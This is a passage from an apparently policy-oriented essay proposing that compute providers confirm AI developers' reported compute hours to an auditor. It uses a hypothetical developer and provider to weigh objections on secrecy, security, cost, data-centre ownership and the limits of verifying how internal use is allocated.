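The corrected total is 144.48 million hours, and internal use falls from 10% of the total to 8.4%. The error had made Larkfield look slightly worse than it was. But the auditor has still not tested the 12.1 million hours of internal use, which come from Larkfield's logs. Next quarter's form will have a separate line for machines that Northgate uses to sell Larkfield's model.

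### Objections to the scheme

The auditor can see the weekly figures without publishing them, and the public version could give a rounded total several months late. This should help answer developers, who will object that the figures are trade secrets. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the more general point that compute providers can verify computing use without disclosing proprietary details. METR's experience suggests that a developer will show an evaluator far more than it will publish.

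Rounding would also help keep the providers from learning about each other. If Larkfield had only two providers and published an exact total, each could subtract its own hours and learn exactly how much the other had supplied. For the same reason, the auditor should never send one provider's form to another.

A file describing every frontier developer's clusters would interest foreign intelligence services, which is a good reason to collect less. The form doesn't have to include street addresses, network details or telemetry, which can stay with the provider. Some risk would remain, because the totals could also be stolen from the auditor, and audit firms are probably easier to break into than hyperscalers.

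Cost is a weaker objection. Providers already count compute hours to bill customers. METR's investigation took roughly 27 person-weeks, and an auditor should need much less time to compare a few forms once the scheme is running. Investigating discrepancies would take longer, but a developer could reduce that work by keeping better accounts.

A harder objection to answer is that the scheme would push developers towards owning their data centres. Anthropic already plans to lease more sites where the landlord may not meter its use. A developer is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a data centre just to avoid a form, but the form could sway a close decision. Counting owned machines towards the threshold would remove part of the incentive to own, though the auditor would still have weaker evidence about those machines.

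The most serious objection is that people would take a confirmed total as proof that the developer had described its internal use honestly. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can verify both the amount and the allocation of computing, either now or soon. A provider can confirm the amount well, but checking the allocation depends mostly on the developer's logs.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against companies with strong reasons to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, Larkfield's margin of error would be 8.7 million hours, nearly three-quarters of the internal use it declared.

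The auditor can reduce the danger by wording its published statement carefully. An honest statement about Larkfield might read: "Northgate confirmed the total. We found no unexplained difference above 2%. We did not verify how Larkfield divided its inference between customers and staff." If Larkfield quotes only the first sentence in a press release, the auditor should have the right to publish the other two.
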